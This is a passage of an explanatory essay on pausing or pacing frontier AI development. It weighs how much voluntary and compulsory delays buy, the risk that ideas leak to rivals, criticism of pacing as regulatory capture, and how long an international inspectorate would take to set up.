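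In the example with a four-year lead time, delaying the capability by one year would move the best time to start from a year ago to today. Voluntary delays so far have been much shorter. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its competitors have not agreed to wait. Four compulsory waits of 90 days would total almost a year, but would delay the capability by less than that if research continued during them.

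A single company can't safely plan to stop just before the danger point either. Hatz describes Ord's argument, based on Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project, that key ideas would leak even under wartime secrecy. Rival teams would therefore stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work. Lifland and colleagues similarly think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher.

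Opponents also see pacing as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A delay would also postpone AI's benefits, such as new medicines, and any decision to delay should take that into account.

Compulsory pacing needs its own institutions to test models, decide which training is too risky and check that companies are waiting. Even if each stage matched the fastest example from earlier treaties, an international inspectorate would take three years and eight months from the start of negotiations to its first inspection. A pause that began now would have to rely for that long on trust or on whatever checks governments could improvise.

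The time gained also helps only if governments use it to build institutions. If a pause delays the capability by a year but legislators start work a year later as a result, the institutions are just as likely to be late.
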